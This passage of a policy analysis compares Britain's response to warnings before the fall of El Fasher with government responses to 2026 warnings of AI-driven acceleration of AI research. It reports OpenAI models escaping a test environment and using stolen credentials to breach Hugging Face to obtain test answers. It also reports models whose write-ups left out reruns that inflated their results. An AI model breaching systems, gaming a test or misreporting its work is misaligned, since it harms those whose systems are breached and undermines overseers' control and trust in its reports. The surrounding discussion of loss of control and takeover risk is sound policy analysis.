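The same governments behaved very differently over Ukraine. The American government published its own intelligence about Russia's plans, whereas over Sudan, if Raymond is right, British officials hoped that a university's public health researchers would publish instead. But Russia was already an adversary, so accusing it in public put few valuable relationships at risk. Ukraine is also in Europe and had far more public attention. The comparison shows that governments can speak openly about a coming attack when they want to, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that governments cared less about the Sudanese.

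Britain's conduct before and after the fall of El Fasher is a better comparison, because the country, the RSF and the main foreign backer stayed the same. Britain called an emergency Security Council session for 30 October and announced another £5 million in aid, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In February 2026 it launched a coalition of governments to prevent atrocities in Sudan. When the RSF threatened El Obeid that June, the Foreign Office sent specific instructions to its embassies, and ministers raised the danger with Egypt and the UAE. Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, called this "clearly a better model".

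Chapman still refused to condemn the UAE publicly. By then Britain had more staff, more attention from ministers and the example of El Fasher, so a lack of these probably doesn't explain its silence. Either ministers sincerely believed silence gave them influence, or they valued the relationship with the UAE too much to risk it.

The United States had more influence over the UAE than Britain did, and signed a major defence partnership with it in autumn 2024. It also worked with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt in a group called the Quad, which issued a joint statement on the war in September 2025. These facts don't show what American officials advised their presidents to do about El Fasher, or what the presidents refused, so the verdicts below cover only Britain.

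### The diagnosis

| Explanation | Verdict | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warnings | They don't explain the inaction in the last month | High | A British intelligence assessment from September 2025 that expected the city to hold |
| Unclear costs and benefits | They explain why there was no protection force | High | Evidence that Russia would have accepted one |
| Unclear costs and benefits | They explain the silence about the UAE | Low | An assessment from the time that predicted a public accusation would backfire |
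| Risk-averse institutions | They discouraged warnings and helped to narrow the options | Moderate | The October 2024 options paper, with the record of who chose and why |
| Lack of will (narrow sense) | Ministers would spend money and time, but not put the relationship with the UAE at serious risk | Moderate | Records of ministers threatening the UAE with real penalties in private |

The verdict on will is only moderate because Chapman's argument about influence is reasonable and because nobody outside the government has seen what ministers said to the UAE. The verdict also concerns Britain's conduct, not whether Britain could have saved the city. Even a British government prepared to break with the UAE might have failed, because the RSF had several foreign suppliers and had ignored the Security Council for more than a year.

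An inquiry could start with the cable that Raymond's team drafted on 26 September 2025. If it reached London, the reply would show what officials believed a month before the city fell and whether anyone asked ministers to reconsider. If the officer never sent it, institutional caution would explain more of the failure to act in the final month than the table indicates.

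## Which explanation carries over to warnings of rapid AI acceleration

Warnings of AI acceleration are predictions that AI progress is about to speed up sharply, usually because AI is doing more of the research that improves AI. Nobody knows yet whether the danger is real, so analysts can record how clear the warnings look before anyone learns the outcome. This makes hindsight bias less of a problem than it was for El Fasher. But the same uncertainty means that a government that does nothing may turn out to have been right.

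*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the American AI company Anthropic, describes how the acceleration might happen. AI companies already hand much of their coding to AI. With enough computing power, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

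*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would follow if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten "grand challenges", including AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and new ways to concentrate power. They argue that we can't leave some of these for a trustworthy superintelligent AI to solve, because they would arise too early or the chance to deal with them would pass.

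The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform policymakers, is more guarded. The law firm Wiggin quotes its assessment that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically".

### Warnings of speed and warnings of harm

These warnings usually claim both that AI progress will speed up and that the speed will do harm. A leader can accept the first claim and doubt the second. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, comes close to that position in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

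The main argument linking speed to harm is that people could lose control of AI systems. These systems sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic fears that if each generation of AI builds the next, rare cases of misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder).

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader sees a 60 percent chance that AI research will accelerate sharply within two years, and a 10 percent chance that such an acceleration would end in catastrophe if governments did nothing. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. Strong new evidence of acceleration might raise the 60 percent to 90, which would bring the overall risk to only 9 percent. Evidence that instead raised the 10 percent to 30 would triple the overall risk to 18 percent. Most of the recent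 measurements concern the chance of acceleration, but the chance that acceleration would end in catastrophe matters at least as much.

One incident in July 2026 bears on the second. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). This is good evidence that developers can lose control of a model for a time, but much weaker evidence that they would lose control permanently.

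### How clear the signs are

The best evidence of speed is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, a small team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

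The uncertainty is large. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

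Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, also supports this. It estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extending a six-month trend that far is risky, because the tasks AI takes over last will probably be the hardest.

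Two leading AI models did badly when researchers gave them a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent on a stricter one that accounted for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

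Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still could not match it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and notes that most tests cover only narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

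Both sets of findings can be true, because AI can double the pace of well-specified work while people still supply the best ideas and check the results. METR itself wrote that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life". Doubling the pace would fit only a year of progress into six months, and compressing a decade into a year would require a tenfold pace.

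Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a reason not to dismiss the warnings. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress, though company leaders, who issue many of the warnings, had expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecast was that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

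### Thresholds and requests

The main public statements of 2026 differ greatly in whether they specify what the recipient should do and when.

| Statement | Point at which to act | Request |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February | None | None |
| Anthropic, June | None | An option to slow or temporarily pause AI development |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | None | US support for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down |
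| OpenAI's chief scientist, November | Limits based on measurements of the models | Companies stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough |

The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). That suits a scientific review, but it leaves a minister with nothing to approve. Anthropic promised in June to "take actions" towards a credible slowdown or pause, without specifying which (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July statement. Nolan calls its wording careful and slightly vague, and notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

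The most precise proposal is from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested in November that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could presumably make a model much better at research without reaching the limit.

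Companies have also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, where AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. The definition leaves room for argument, since if the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had not reached the company's own critical levels for automated research, according to FutureSearch.

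These thresholds work only if companies are willing to admit they have crossed them. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have met that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

Anthropic also published a less alarming account in August than it gave METR. The company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and judged that the public report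 understated the acceleration. Government readers of the public version therefore received a weaker warning than the company's own analysis supported.

### What governments could do

The least burdensome option is a duty to report. Anthropic has proposed three measures that companies could publish: how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. A reporting duty would take some staff time and might expose trade secrets, but it would provide better information and would not slow anything down. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that evidence about automated research depends on what companies choose to release, and that the most extreme scenarios are hard to detect or rule out in advance. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic so that legislators can read the unredacted report, a proposal by the journalist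 Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports.

A second option is an emergency power. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting the government block dangerous models and counted automated research among the dangers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A power over releases alone would miss much of the problem, because the acceleration comes from models that companies use internally to build the next ones.

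The most demanding option is to slow or pause development in the hope that safety research can catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement for this reason, though he expects progress still to seem fast. He also acknowledges that delay would postpone cures. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die during a long pause who could have been saved, even if the pause also made a catastrophe less likely.

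Opponents of a pause most often cite China. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the less cautious side might take the lead. But if American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could spend up to eight months on safety before anyone overtook them. A longer pause would need an agreement, and some experts suggest one modelled on nuclear arms control, with each side verifying what the other does.

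Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same difficulty among companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down. But the companies may be in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each would rather slow down if it could be sure the others would too. The difference is in how one company values racing alone, as these invented scores show:

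| What happens | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In an assurance game, reliable verification might be enough, because a company that knows its rival has slowed down scores 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would score 4 by racing instead of 3 by slowing down, so someone also has to punish cheating. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to survive. Someone who believes that will see an assurance game, while an executive who thinks the danger is small and the winner will dominate the market will see a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement about harm also affects whether an agreement could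 work.

The downsides of acting are therefore a strong explanation for inaction on a pause. Even people who want a pause don't yet know how to verify one, and the expected harm could outweigh the benefit if only the careful side complied. The downsides are a weak explanation for inaction on reporting duties, which require no agreement with China.

### Who would take the blame, and who is warning

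A president who slowed AI down and saw no disaster would face visible blame for lost growth and any Chinese gains. Successful prevention would also be harder to demonstrate than in Kigali, where a raid on an arms cache would produce rifles to show, because the dangerous AI system would never have been built. If the disaster did happen, blame would be spread across companies and governments, and in the worst case nobody would survive to assign it. The blame threshold therefore implies that officials would want near certainty before acting.

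The other half of the institutional explanation, that cautious officials keep warnings from their leaders, fits the AI case poorly. The July signatories addressed Washington directly and in public, so no American official could withhold their message the way UN headquarters withheld Dallaire's cable.

The larger problem is who sends the warnings. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics of the July statement accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. They also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

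The usual reply to that last question is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. This is a better excuse for refusing a long pause than a short one, since, according to Axios, OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach.

Whether the rules would favour the warner depends on what they require. Expensive licensing would probably protect large companies from small competitors, while a common limit on capability would hurt the leader by stopping it while the others caught up. Anthropic's milder public report in August shows that commercial interest does not always push a company towards alarm. Anthropic's statement to investors is also hard to interpret, because the risk of being sued for misleading investors encourages accuracy but also leads lawyers to list remote risks.

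Warnings from people who lose something by speaking are easier to trust. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and drew wide attention to AI safety (Perrigo, *The AI Tipping Point*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Governments could rely less on sources with a stake in the outcome by employing their own evaluators.

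### What Washington's conduct shows about will

President Donald Trump's statements about AI in the autumn of 2026 don't show a settled view. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

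Statements like these are weak evidence for or against political will. The word "hoax" could reflect motivated disbelief. But three weeks later the president set up a task force under an intelligence chief, possibly to get more information, as people with honest doubts tend to do. The task force's budget, its access to the companies and the questions it asks would be better evidence than its name. The condition about China is an argument about the downsides of acting, and a president who cared a great deal about the danger could sincerely make it.

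The administration's earlier actions are more informative. In the two months before the July statement, it restricted several leading models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar, according to Nolan. The administration was therefore willing to impose real losses on two of the country's most prominent companies over capabilities that their models already had.

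The two responses are useful to compare because they involved the same president and the same companies in the same year. Officials responded within weeks to what existing models could do, but more slowly and less forcefully to predictions that AI would soon improve itself. The most likely reasons are that the first danger was easier to identify and its remedy was simpler. But the comparison is imperfect, because delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its research.

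The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is another test. It has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued that the ban would criminalise AI systems already in use. A legislator who agrees has a reason to oppose the bill even if they care just as much about the danger. By November Casar was calling a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Political will in the broad sense is clearly missing, since too few decision-makers agree on a remedy, but these facts provide little evidence about will in the narrow sense.

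We can separate unwillingness from considered disagreement only if we know what officials believed. For example, one could test the claim that between September and November 2026 the president's senior advisers thought automated AI research posed a serious danger but rejected a reporting requirement they expected to help. Documents showing that they thought the danger remote or the requirement useless would refute it.

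Low concern is a less likely explanation for inaction on AI warnings than on atrocity warnings, because an AI catastrophe would threaten leaders themselves, their families and their voters. The victims in Rwanda and El Fasher were foreigners to leaders abroad, who could treat the stakes as small. If nearly everyone strongly wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, differences in what they do are more likely to come from what they believe about the danger and the remedies.

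Governments exposed to the same danger may still fail to act, because each is tempted to let the others bear the burden of reducing it. Leaders also expect to gain from AI, whereas Clinton stood to gain nothing from the killing in Rwanda. A leader who wants faster growth or a military advantage may accept a risk to everyone. That would be a failure of will in the narrow sense if the leader believed the risk was serious.

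### The argument for restraint

Some people think governments should wait when warnings are uncertain. According to Wiggin, the Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Waiting has a good deal in its favour here, because there is much less evidence of harm than of speed, a badly designed ban could last for years, and better information has been arriving every few months. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gains it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes and disputes that estimate. By November METR had measured something close to a doubling.

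That history also shows why waiting is dangerous. An estimate that made the threshold look far off was out of date in about half a year. If the pace has doubled, AI will progress as much during a year spent building a verification system as it used to in two years. In an essay published in June, Amodei called the policy apparatus "slow and rickety". A government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts may finish too late.

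Restraint is therefore a good argument against an immediate pause, but not against measures that improve information or prepare for a later decision. A government could reasonably refuse to slow AI down today while requiring reports from companies and working out how to verify a pause. The July signatories asked for something close to this.

### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | How well it carries over | What would change the ranking |
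|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclear costs and benefits | Very well for a pause, poorly for reporting duties | A tested way to verify a pause, or a Chinese offer to join one |
| 2 | Vague warnings | Well for harm and timing, poorly for speed | An agreed threshold for harm, or publication of METR's redacted evidence |
| 3 | Lack of will (narrow sense) | Possible, but little evidence separates it from disagreement | Records of officials who believed the danger and still refused cheap steps |
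| 4 | Risk-averse institutions | Partly: fear of blame carries over, filtered warnings mostly don't | Evidence that officials held back warnings from the president or Congress |

The risks of acting rank first because they would remain even if the warnings became perfectly clear. A president who was certain that AI would soon improve itself would still not know whether a pause would hold or what China would do. The vagueness of the warnings is a close second. The gap between the two explanations may widen, since measurements of the speed of AI progress improved greatly during 2026, while nobody has agreed on comparable measurements of harm.

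Lack of political will ranks higher as an explanation for failing to take measures that cost little. If the administration's own task force tells it that the danger is serious and it still lets companies decide what to disclose, the cost of acting and the vagueness of the warnings will explain little of its inaction. Institutional explanations rank last, mainly because officials restricted powerful models within weeks. That ranking is the least certain, because evidence of caution within government may be in papers that nobody outside has seen, as it was for years after Rwanda.
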